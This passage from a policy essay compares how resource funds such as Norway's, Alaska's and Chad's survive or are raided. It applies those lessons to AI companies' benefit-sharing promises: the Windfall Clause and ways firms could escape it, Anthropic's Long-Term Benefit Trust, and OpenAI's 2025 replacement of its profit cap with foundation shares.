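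Selection can also make a good rule look bad. The World Bank demanded strict rules from Chad because it did not trust the government, and nobody demanded them from Norway. If strict rules mostly go to governments that are likely to break them, they will have a poor record even if they help, much as intensive care units have a high death rate. Morrison writes in a memo on the resource curse that weak governments have had little success either with giving up control of the revenue or with committing to spend it in certain ways, but selection could account for some of that record.

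Timor-Leste is the closest thing to a test of Norway's design in another country. It copied much of the design but has still regularly overspent, so the design is clearly not enough by itself. The two countries differ in so many other ways, including how urgently their people need the money, that comparing them cannot show why Timor-Leste overspent.

Adding countries to a statistical test helps less than one might expect, because eight features that a fund either has or lacks can occur in 256 combinations, and the IMF's larger study covered 31 countries.

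Better evidence would come from comparing different promises in the same place. During Alaska's 2016 budget crisis, the governor cut the dividend by about half, but nobody spent the principal. Differences in political culture or oil prices cannot explain why only the principal was spared, because those conditions were the same for both promises. Legal protection is a likely explanation, though the principal may also have been spared because the earnings reserve was easier to spend. A list of failed raids, with the reason each one failed, would also help, because we can learn little about a fund's defenses if no politician has tried to raid it.

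Researchers could also compare countries that narrowly adopted a protection with countries that narrowly rejected it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Any of these approaches requires a record of each fund's rules and when they changed. *Managing the Public Trust* (Bauer, Toledano and Rietveld, 2014), a survey for the Natural Resource Governance Institute, provides part of that record. It profiles funds based on their laws, regulations and policies, and experts reviewed each profile. But even careful readers can misjudge a law. In 2007 Humphreys and Sandbu listed Alaska's dividend as having constitutional protection, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that it had none.

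### Why a limit on spending is not enough

The breach condition implies that a feature can protect a fund either by increasing what the government loses from a raid or by reducing what it gains. Humphreys and Sandbu focus on the gain. In their model, a government overspends even though it would like to save, because its rivals may win the next election and spend the savings on their own supporters.

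Suppose a governing party has 100 to spend over two terms and an even chance of losing the election between the two. Whoever governs spends everything on its own supporters, and the benefit to them rises with the square root of the amount. If the party were sure of staying in office, it would spend 50 in each term. Since it may lose, it does best to spend 80 in the first term.

| Arrangement | Spent now | Governing party's expected benefit | Opposition's expected benefit |
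|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| Limit of 50 | 50 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Limit of 50, and the next government must share its 50 equally | 50 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

The limit alone makes the governing party worse off, which gives that party a reason to repeal it. Both parties gain if the limit comes with a guarantee about how the next government will divide the money. In Humphreys and Sandbu's fuller version, each party also cares somewhat about the other's supporters, but a fund still needs some agreement on what the savings will pay for. However, the opposition must still honor the guarantee after it wins.

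Evidence from the United States fits the model. *Essays on the political economy of state government saving*, a dissertation on American states since World War II, found that states saved less when control of the legislature was likely to change hands.

The model also helps explain why some funds lasted without much protection. Humphreys and Sandbu note that the presidents of Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan controlled their countries' oil funds and could set their spending by decree. Both funds still hold tens of billions of dollars. A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades has a selfish reason to save, but that reason disappears once his position is in danger.

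### Constitutions and clear rules

A constitutional limit makes a fund harder to raid because the government has to win a second, more difficult contest. To spend the Permanent Fund's principal, Alaska's politicians would need two-thirds of each house and then a majority of voters. The principal has survived since 1976, which is the best evidence for this kind of protection.

A constitution protects a fund only from the risks its text covers, and Alaska's does not cover inflation. A constitution can also work against saving, as when Nigeria's governors invoked the country's constitution to claim the Excess Crude Account.

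Clear deposit and withdrawal rules make a breach easy to notice and hard to explain away. Humphreys and Sandbu recommend them, but Ossowski advises against rigid rules because so many governments have changed or ignored them. In 1999 and 2000, Venezuela had to borrow to make the deposits its fund required, at a higher interest rate than the fund earned, and then temporarily suspended the fund's operations. Chile, Norway and Timor-Leste have more flexible funds that receive surpluses and cover deficits.

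A rule can be clear without being rigid. Norway's guideline is a single percentage, but the government may exceed it in a bad year. Venezuela's rule required deposits even when the state had no money to save. A rule also has to cover every source of income. Chad's law left out the bonuses that oil companies paid when they signed their contracts, and the government spent its first oil money on the military.

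Clarity did not protect Guyana's savings, because the government simply replaced its easily understood 2021 scale with a looser one.

### Money held abroad

Norway bars its oil fund from investing at home, which keeps ministers from using the fund to do favors there. Holding money abroad can also protect it from someone who seizes the country. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait's government in exile could still draw on its foreign investments.

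None of these features prevents a lawful withdrawal. Guyana keeps its fund at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but in 2025 it withdrew nearly as much as it deposited. Humphreys and Sandbu suggest investments that a government cannot sell for a fixed number of years, but add that these help little if the government can borrow instead, as Ghana did. Foreign governments can also freeze money held abroad, as they did with roughly half of Russia's reserves in 2022.

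### Who has to agree?

If several bodies must approve a withdrawal, a government that wants to withdraw money has to persuade or compensate the other bodies. This works only when the bodies want different things, and Nigeria's three levels of government did not. Norway needs only a vote in parliament, but the governing parties often lack a majority there, so they have to bargain with rivals who may later control the fund. Humphreys and Sandbu call this a real but not very deep division of power. For countries with a weak opposition, they propose requiring the opposition's signature for each withdrawal, or letting one body decide how much to spend and another decide what to spend it on.

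A fund's durability also depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. In Alaska, the principal stays in place without agreement on an amendment, but residents get no dividend unless one is approved, so a single veto was enough to cut it in 2016. Consent requirements protect the default outcome, so they would weaken a pledge under which a company's board had to approve each payment.

### Reports and recipients

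Public reporting makes raiding a fund more politically damaging because voters and rivals can see that it has happened. It also lets parties that alternate in power show restraint on the condition that the others do the same, since each can check what the last government did. Norway publishes a figure that allows this check with every budget, whereas Nigeria did not publish most of the rules for its Excess Crude Account.

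Reporting fails when the people who read the reports approve of the spending or cannot punish it. Timor-Leste's parliament usually accepts the government's explanation for overspending. Chad put citizens' representatives on a body that supervised its oil spending, but Humphreys and Sandbu report that the body lacked skilled staff. It also had to rely on the government for information about what the oil companies had paid.

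A fund is politically harder to raid when a group has a claim to its money, because people who lose money may vote against whoever took it. Alaska's dividend formula held for more than thirty years, whereas Alberta, which owed residents no dividend, stopped its deposits after eleven. But claimants defend their payments, not necessarily the savings. According to Ossowski, Alaskans came to regard the dividend as an entitlement, and at times the state paid dividends and made deposits while it was borrowing elsewhere. Nigeria's governors also had a claim, and they used it to get the country's account emptied.

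### Outside enforcement and agreement at the start

An outside enforcer can penalize a government in ways that its own courts and voters cannot. The World Bank could penalize Chad only while Chad owed it money. Humphreys and Sandbu propose a stronger enforcer, a "global clearing house" that would hold countries' resource funds. It would pay out only under the agreed rules, change those rules only after a delay, and freeze the account after a coup. If the clearing house broke its contract, it could face prosecution in its home country.

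No such clearing house exists. It would have an important advantage over the World Bank, because it would already hold the savings and would not need to threaten anyone. But it could not make a government send it next year's oil money, so outside custody protects past deposits much better than future ones.

Unlike the other features, broad agreement at the founding reduces the number of people who want to break the rule. When rival parties have helped to write it, a new government is less likely to see it as something its opponents imposed. Ossowski credits political consensus with helping Chile to meet its budget rule throughout the boom, though Chile eased the rule in the last year. Only one side supported Guyana's 2019 law, and the other side replaced it. Timor-Leste is again the counterexample. Its parliament adopted the fund's law with broad support, but consensus can shift toward spending,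 and later governments overspent.

The table compares seven promises on the features, with Alaska's principal and dividend in separate columns. "Partly" means the feature existed but had a serious gap. Norway and Timor-Leste differ only in the last row.

| Feature | Norway | Timor-Leste | Alaska: principal | Alaska: dividend | Guyana, 2019 law | Nigeria | Chad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the constitution | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
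| Clear rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Money held abroad | Yes | Yes | Partly | Does not apply | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Independent consent to a raid | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Public reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Claimant group | Through the budget | Through the budget | Dividend recipients | Dividend recipients | No | State governors | No |
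| Outside enforcer | No | No | No | No | No | No | World Bank |
| Broad agreement at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Result | Savings grew | Regular overspending | Intact, but exposed to inflation | Below the formula since 2016 | New law in 2021 | Almost empty by 2023 | Looser law in 2005 |

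## Can an AI company bind itself in law?

An AI company can bind itself in law because it can't change the law, and courts can force it to pay what it owes, at least while it is weaker than the state. A government that wants to spend its savings, by contrast, can usually change the law that protects them. How firmly a company binds itself depends on the legal form it chooses. The Windfall Clause is the most detailed attempt to write a sharing promise that an AI company could sign.

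### The terms of the Windfall Clause

In the version that O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020, a firm would compare its yearly profit before income tax with the output of the whole world economy. It would then pay a percentage of each slice of profit, much as people pay income tax by bracket. They offer these rates as an illustration:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share of the slice that the firm pays |
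|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060 and world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The firm pays nothing on its first $268 billion. It pays 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

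In 2018, Apple's profit was about 0.06 percent of world output, so the company would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues placed only Saudi Aramco above 0.1 percent and found no firm in history that had reached 1 percent.

The small payments in the second bracket have a legal purpose. A firm that has paid for several years will find it hard to persuade a court that it never intended to be bound. The early payments would also let the recipient set up its procedures while little money was at stake.

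The money would go to a "distributor", the other party to the contract, which would spend it or pass it on. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the distributor's design open. They discuss whether to divide the money by country or by population, whether people should elect some of the distributor's decision makers, and whether individuals should be able to challenge its decisions in court. They also suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to make signing more attractive. Firms may not sign without that influence, but a winner could use it to weaken its promise while still paying everything it owes.

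### How a firm could keep its profit below the trigger

A firm can reduce its payment by spending more, which lowers its profit. In the 20 percent bracket, an extra dollar of spending reduces the payment by just 20 cents, so the firm gains only if the spending is worth more than 80 cents to it. A larger training run might easily be worth that much to an AI company.

Accounting choices can lower reported profit without any extra spending. Under American rules, companies generally count research as a cost in the year it happens, while under international rules they spread some development costs over later years. A company that assumes its chips will last three years instead of six reports less profit in the first three years and more afterward. The brackets apply to each year's profit separately, so moving profit from an extraordinary year to an ordinary one can lower the rate on it.

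Reported profit can also differ greatly from cash income without any attempt to hide money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion but reported a loss of about $80 billion, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The loss came from revaluing notes that convert into Anthropic shares, which had risen in value. At the 2017 level of world output, payments under the Windfall Clause would begin at a profit of $81 billion. An $80 billion accounting loss could therefore reduce a profit of $160 billion to just below that threshold.

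Splitting up would save the firm the most. If the firm with $5 trillion in profit became two firms with $2.5 trillion each, neither firm's profit would reach 1 percent of world output, and each would owe $22.32 billion. Together they would pay $44.64 billion, about 9 percent of what the single firm would owe.

O'Keefe and colleagues would count profits on a consolidated basis, which includes a company's subsidiaries, and extend the promise to its affiliates. The affiliate provision would have to cover a new parent company or a sister company under the same parent, because consolidated accounts would leave them out. It might still miss a business that the firm spun off to its own shareholders, since a court may not see two companies as affiliated if thousands of investors own both and nobody controls both.

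Moving to another country wouldn't by itself lower the payment, because the clause covers worldwide profits. But it could make a judgment harder to enforce if the company moved all its offices, bank accounts and data centers to a country whose courts didn't recognize the judgment.

A different trigger would close some of these gaps. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on a company's market value, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. They also suggest having the company issue shares to a nonprofit once it reaches the trigger. In their shorter paper, they say careful drafting can prevent some evasion, but the clause alone probably can't deal with a firm that deliberately ignores its commitments.

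### May directors give away future profits?

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the best interests of the corporation and its stockholders. This duty does not necessarily rule out a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Delaware law lets corporations donate to charity, and under the business judgment rule, its courts rarely second-guess a business decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal interest in it.

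Gifts must also be reasonable in size. Delaware courts treat the federal limit on deductible corporate gifts, 10 percent of taxable income, as a helpful guide. The leading case concerned Occidental Petroleum's support for an art museum. One side put the gift at 7 percent of a year's net income and the other at 15 to 17 percent, and the courts approved the settlement without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern American case in which a court had struck down a company's charitable gift.

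Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, payments pass 10 percent of profit once profit exceeds about 1.9 percent of world output. They argue that the size of these payments doesn't matter, because a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the firm signed. They compare the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, a year in which investors had valued the company at only $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Few people would call the original grant unlawful because the company succeeded, even though that sum would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company.

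This argument works well for a firm that will probably never owe anything, but it weakens as the firm becomes more likely to win. Better odds and earlier payments can raise the expected cost of signing from about $649 million to about $189 billion, as calculated earlier. Directors would struggle to describe a promise that large as an ordinary gift made for goodwill. Delaware law therefore gives boards another reason to sign before their company becomes a likely winner.

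A company that wants to promise more at a late stage could ask its stockholders to approve the promise, or put it in the charter before selling them shares. In China, the Company Law that O'Keefe and colleagues examined required companies to "bear social responsibilities", but courts did not enforce the requirement.

Being allowed to sign the contract also doesn't oblige directors to pay. If breaking it would cost less than keeping it, they could argue that a breach serves the corporation, and the business judgment rule might protect that decision too.

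### Who can change the promise, and who can sue?

The table compares five legal instruments. The answers assume a company in Delaware, though the details depend on how the lawyers write each document.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can sue | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | The other party, sometimes a named beneficiary | Payment of the sum owed |
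| Corporate charter | The board and stockholders together | Stockholders | An end to acts that violate the charter |
| Public benefit corporation status | The board and stockholders together | Stockholders with large enough holdings | Possibly an end to the decision, but rarely a payment |
| Special shares held by a trust | Whoever the charter and trust agreement name | The trustees, and others whom the trust agreement names | Recognition of the directors whom the trust elected |
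| Irrevocable transfer of shares | Not the giver; a court in limited circumstances | The charity or trustees, and usually the state attorney general | Return of misused assets, or removal of trustees |

A contract works best when the company owes a definite sum. Courts generally don't enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so the distributor would have to give something in return, or the parties could use a deed, which English law enforces without an exchange. Some American courts also make an exception for pledges to charities. Once the contract is valid and a formula fixes the amount, the distributor can sue for a debt without having to prove a loss.

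Damages are harder to prove when a promise is vaguer. Suppose a company signs a contract with a distributor promising poorer countries cheap access to its AI, then raises the price. The distributor itself has lost nothing, and nobody can say exactly what millions of people would have done with the cheaper service, so a court might award the distributor only a token sum.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dealt with a small version of this problem in *Beswick v Beswick* in 1967. A coal merchant gave his business to his nephew in return for a promise to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week. The nephew paid once and stopped. The merchant's estate had lost little or nothing, so damages would probably have been nominal, and the court ordered the nephew to make the payments. A judge could do the same for a clear promise to an AI fund, but would be reluctant to spend decades supervising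 a promise to "benefit humanity".

The parties could agree in advance on a large payment for any breach, but English courts refuse to enforce such a term if it is a penalty. Under the test that the UK Supreme Court adopted in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* in 2015, a term is a penalty if it imposes a burden out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Courts still use an older rule for simple cases, and it is stricter about debts. If a party fails to pay a sum of money, the contract cannot punish it by requiring a larger sum, beyond a reasonable rate of interest.

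This makes it harder to deter a winner that has a fair chance of escaping judgment. If the chance of losing in court is 60 percent, deterrence requires a clause setting the payment at 1.67 times the debt, which looks much like a penalty. Lawyers might instead set the original obligation at the higher figure and offer a discount for paying on time, but English courts look at the substance of an agreement, so they might not accept the relabeling. American courts also restrict penalties.

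The most serious weakness of a contract is that its parties can renegotiate it. A distributor facing ten years of litigation may accept half of what it is owed. English law lets people outside a contract enforce it if the contract says so and identifies them, at least as a class. Once those outsiders have accepted or relied on the promise, the parties generally need their consent to change it, unless the contract provides otherwise. An AI company could therefore make its promise safer by naming several beneficiaries with different interests and requiring each to approve any reduction.

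### Charters and public benefit corporations

A company can write a sharing rule into its charter, the founding document that overrides its bylaws. In Delaware, the board normally has to propose any change to the charter, and holders of a majority of the voting power have to approve it, though the charter can require a larger majority. But the people whose money is at stake cast the votes, and members of the public who were supposed to benefit can't sue. The company may also be able to move its incorporation to a state with different rules, as Tesla's shareholders agreed it should in 2024.

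A public benefit corporation states a public purpose in its charter. Its directors must balance that purpose, stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public offering, gives the company's purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

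Public benefit corporation status does more to let directors share gains than to let anyone else force them to. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, illustrates this with the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk. The law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors could not have refused such a high offer just because they distrusted Musk. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. The same freedom would help a board defend a large gift against an angry investor, but it would also protect a board that gave nothing and argued that humanity gained more from further research.

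Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $110 a share, a committed charity could afford the roughly 18,000 Anthropic shares needed to sue. Winning would be much harder, because the statute protects any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Delaware also lets a company give up its public benefit status with an ordinary majority vote, although it required two-thirds until 2020.

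Companies must report to stockholders on their public benefit at least every two years, and Anthropic has promised to do so every year. Its first report, Anthropic (2026), assesses the company's progress under five headings, one of which is that everyone shares in AI's benefits. Publishing the report makes backsliding easier to notice, as Norway's yearly percentage does, but Anthropic chose the measures itself and can change them next year.

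### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public purpose from financial pressure. Its trustees hold a special class of shares called Class T. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, and this was due to rise to two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now elects four of the seven directors.

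The seven co-founders control the other three seats. A company they own together holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and holders of ordinary shares have the remaining 49.9 percent, as Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trust has room for five trustees. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Anthropic says it designed these arrangements to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

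The trust does not distribute money, and its Class T shares carry no economic rights, so it would receive nothing from a windfall. Anthropic has separately pledged part of its stock to a fund. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they wanted Anthropic to share its profits, they would have to elect directors who agreed with them and hope those directors followed through.

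*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss account of who controls the company, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. The charter's wording before the listing suggests a less direct power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust could then try to prevent them through the directors it had elected.

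Critics have focused on whether stockholders can remove the trust's powers. An earlier charter let them do so in two ways, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026). From late 2025, one required 85 percent of all voting power and the other required 75 percent of the founders' voting stock. Skeptics objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic defended the override as a failsafe for an untested arrangement, in which the majority needed to change the trust would rise as the trust gained power.

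The September 2026 charter had no such override. As loops points out, converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other stockholders. He concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when he wrote in early October.

After reading the listing documents later that month, Mowshowitz reported that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The filing does create a separate class of stock, Class E, through which employees vote on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust now belongs mainly to people inside the company. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock, but their shares carry no general voting rights. This protects the trust from impatient outside investors but not from founders and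 employees who agree to overrule it. That gap matters for benefit sharing because founders and employees own a lot of stock, so a generous promise would cost them money too.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust's disappearance. If the Class T stock ceases to exist or passes to someone who doesn't share the company's mission, directors will still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. According to the filing, such terms "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Flexibility is reasonable for a structure nobody has tried at this scale, but a company that had won would want it too.

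The trust's membership is changing in the meantime. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had become a trustee. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs joined him in October. Neither took part in founding the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and that it will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

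An owner can sometimes get around an independent board without removing its members. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members "couldn't easily be removed". Unilever bypassed them in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee.

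OpenAI's nonprofit directors had the legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board took him back. Trustees who wanted to impose an expensive sharing plan on Anthropic could face the same threat from employees who own its shares.

### Giving the shares away

An irrevocable transfer leaves the least to enforce. If a company or founder gives shares to an independent charity and keeps no right to take them back, later managers don't have to decide each year whether to pay. The giver generally can't undo the gift just because it has become expensive. A court can change the terms of the gift if they become impossible to carry out, and in most American states the attorney general can sue trustees who misuse the assets.

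Shares also solve much of the accounting problem. A company can hide profits to reduce what it owes under a formula, but it can't easily withhold money from a charity that owns shares without withholding it from every other investor who owns the same kind. If managers move a valuable model to a company they own privately, the charity can sue as a stockholder, and other investors will probably want to join in. In the ten-party example, each party could give a charity 5 percent of its shares before the lottery. The charity would then own 50 of the 1,000 prize whoever won, without relying on the winner to make a payment.

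Yvon Chouinard's family made such a transfer in 2022 with its clothing company, Patagonia. The family gave all of the voting stock, 2 percent of the total, to a trust set up to protect the company's values. The other 98 percent went to a nonprofit that fights environmental damage and receives the profits that Patagonia doesn't reinvest. The family owned the whole company, so no outside shareholder had to agree. The founders of a listed AI company can do this only with their own shares. The company itself can issue new shares to a charity, but that shrinks every other shareholder's stake, so its directors would need to justify the gift under the rules described above.

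A gift of shares can still leave the giver in control. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the shares of two charities. A charity without votes has no say in how the company makes or distributes its wealth, including whether it pays dividends, though it can sell its shares if the terms of the gift allow. It also can't stop the company from issuing more stock. If the number of shares doubles and the charity receives none of the new ones, a 5 percent stake becomes 2.5 percent. This does no harm if investors pay full price, because the company is richer by the amount they paid, but the charity loses money if insiders get the new shares cheaply.

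## What happened to OpenAI's cap on investor profits?

OpenAI promised in 2019 that its nonprofit would own everything the company earned beyond a limited return for investors and employees. In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged that right for ordinary shares and a claim to more shares later. The nonprofit became the largest charity in the United States as a result, but it gave up the part of the promise that would have paid it the most if OpenAI became the winner.

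### A limit of 100 times the investment

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donations could not pay for the computing power the mission required, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and give employees a financial stake (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary.

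First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own any return beyond that. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor separately and expected later investors to accept lower multiples. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and employees, and nearly all the gains would then have gone to the nonprofit.

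Investors and employees signed agreements putting the mission before their returns, and only board members with no financial stake could vote on payouts. But OpenAI left room for changes, writing in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

The caps changed over time, and by 2021 new investors were accepting single-digit multiples of their investment, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post. The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would double about every four years and be about 15 times as high after 15 years. If the reports were right, OpenAI had agreed to loosen the cap considerably before it proposed to remove it.

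### Investors ask for ordinary shares

In September 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would become a more traditional for-profit the following year, and in December OpenAI published a plan to do so, as Fortune (2024) reported. The for-profit arm would become a Delaware public benefit corporation and run the business. The nonprofit would lose control and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, estimates this at 9 to 19 percent of the company.

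According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in OpenAI's last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if the company did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. OpenAI confirmed the general point in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part because they could not get ordinary equity, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on "near-term structure changes".

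Investors had gained bargaining power over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI dropped the cap while it was still a contender, because it needed more money than it could raise on the old terms. Investors could instead back rivals that had no cap. Such competition makes it hard for one company to keep a cap, but a cap on every company would not have put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

OpenAI had also already received some of the benefit of its promise by the time it proposed to change the 2019 structure. In its letter, it quotes former employees who called that structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent", and those recruits had by then done years of work. This is the patent problem that Kydland and Prescott described, except that investors as well as the company wanted to be released from the promise.

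Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing the restructuring in October 2024, and she worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

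OpenAI removed the cap anyway. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* that the company still planned to replace its shareholders' profit-sharing units with more traditional stock. Obsolete quotes Altman's explanation that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer made sense.

Altman's argument is weaker than it sounds. If many companies share the market, few investors will reach a high cap, so keeping it would cost them little. A high cap matters if one company dominates, which Altman could not rule out. His argument works better for the single-digit caps, which investors could reach if OpenAI did well without dominating the market.

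### What the foundation received

The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. All shareholders now own the same kind of stock, with no limit on returns. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from it.

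The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI describes the condition as a rise "after 15 years", though people often describe it as a rise within 15 years. By OpenAI's description, the foundation receives more shares the further the price is above the target when the warrant expires, so it might receive nothing if the price passed the target in year ten but fell back below it by year fifteen.

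The company was worth about $500 billion at the closing. If it never issued another share, a tenfold rise in the share price would make it worth $5 trillion, close to what Apple is worth today. Reaching that in 15 years would take growth of 16.6 percent a year. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in October 2026, the company would still have to quadruple in value to reach $5 trillion. The share price would have to more than quadruple to complete a tenfold rise, because some of the company's added value came from selling new shares.

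Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public. If only the final price counts, this incentive is weaker, because if rushing causes a disaster in year ten, the warrant will probably be worthless. But the warrant still rewards taking risks near the end if the price is just short of the target.

The foundation controls the company through separate Class N shares, which let it appoint every director. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, 2026) points out that the foundation could sell its entire 26 percent and still control the board. The foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares and keep the 26 percent.

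The foundation shares its power over the company's directors with stockholders, who can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain. The foundation's and the company's boards also consist mostly of the same people, including Altman. Even if the law allowed the foundation to act against the company, it would have trouble doing so, because its directors would have to overrule decisions they had made as company directors.

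The newest figures come from OpenAI's first tax filing since the restructuring, which The New York Times obtained. As quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the filing lists about $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. The nonprofit started that year with about $14 million. The $167 billion total is about $20 for each person on Earth.

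The foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly one four-thousandth of its year-end assets, though it had owned the new shares for only two months. Since then it has approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. If it were, American law would generally require it to distribute about 5 percent of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to making society resilient to AI, but it gave no date.

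### Was the old promise worth more?

Let V be what the company is worth and K the most that all the investors and employees with capped returns could ever collect. Ignore the warrant, and also the small stake the nonprofit already had, which a 2023 press report put at about 2 percent. Under the old structure the nonprofit would own V − K, or nothing if V is below K. Under the new one it owns 0.26V. The old claim is worth more when

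V − K > 0.26V, or equivalently V > K/0.74, which is about 1.35K.

OpenAI has not published K. The table assumes $1 trillion purely as an illustration.

| Value of the company | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
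| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The nonprofit's new stake pays even if OpenAI is only an ordinary success, in which case the old promise of profits above the cap would have paid nothing. But that promise was made for the case where AI proves transformative, when it would have been worth the most.

Even a small chance of that case can make the old claim worth more than the shares. If the company will be worth either $1 trillion or $20 trillion, the old claim has the higher expected value when the chance of $20 trillion is above about 1.9 percent. A charity might still prefer the shares, because it can sell some of them to pay for medical research now. But people who expect AI to transform the economy, as OpenAI's leaders do, should put the chance well above 2 percent.

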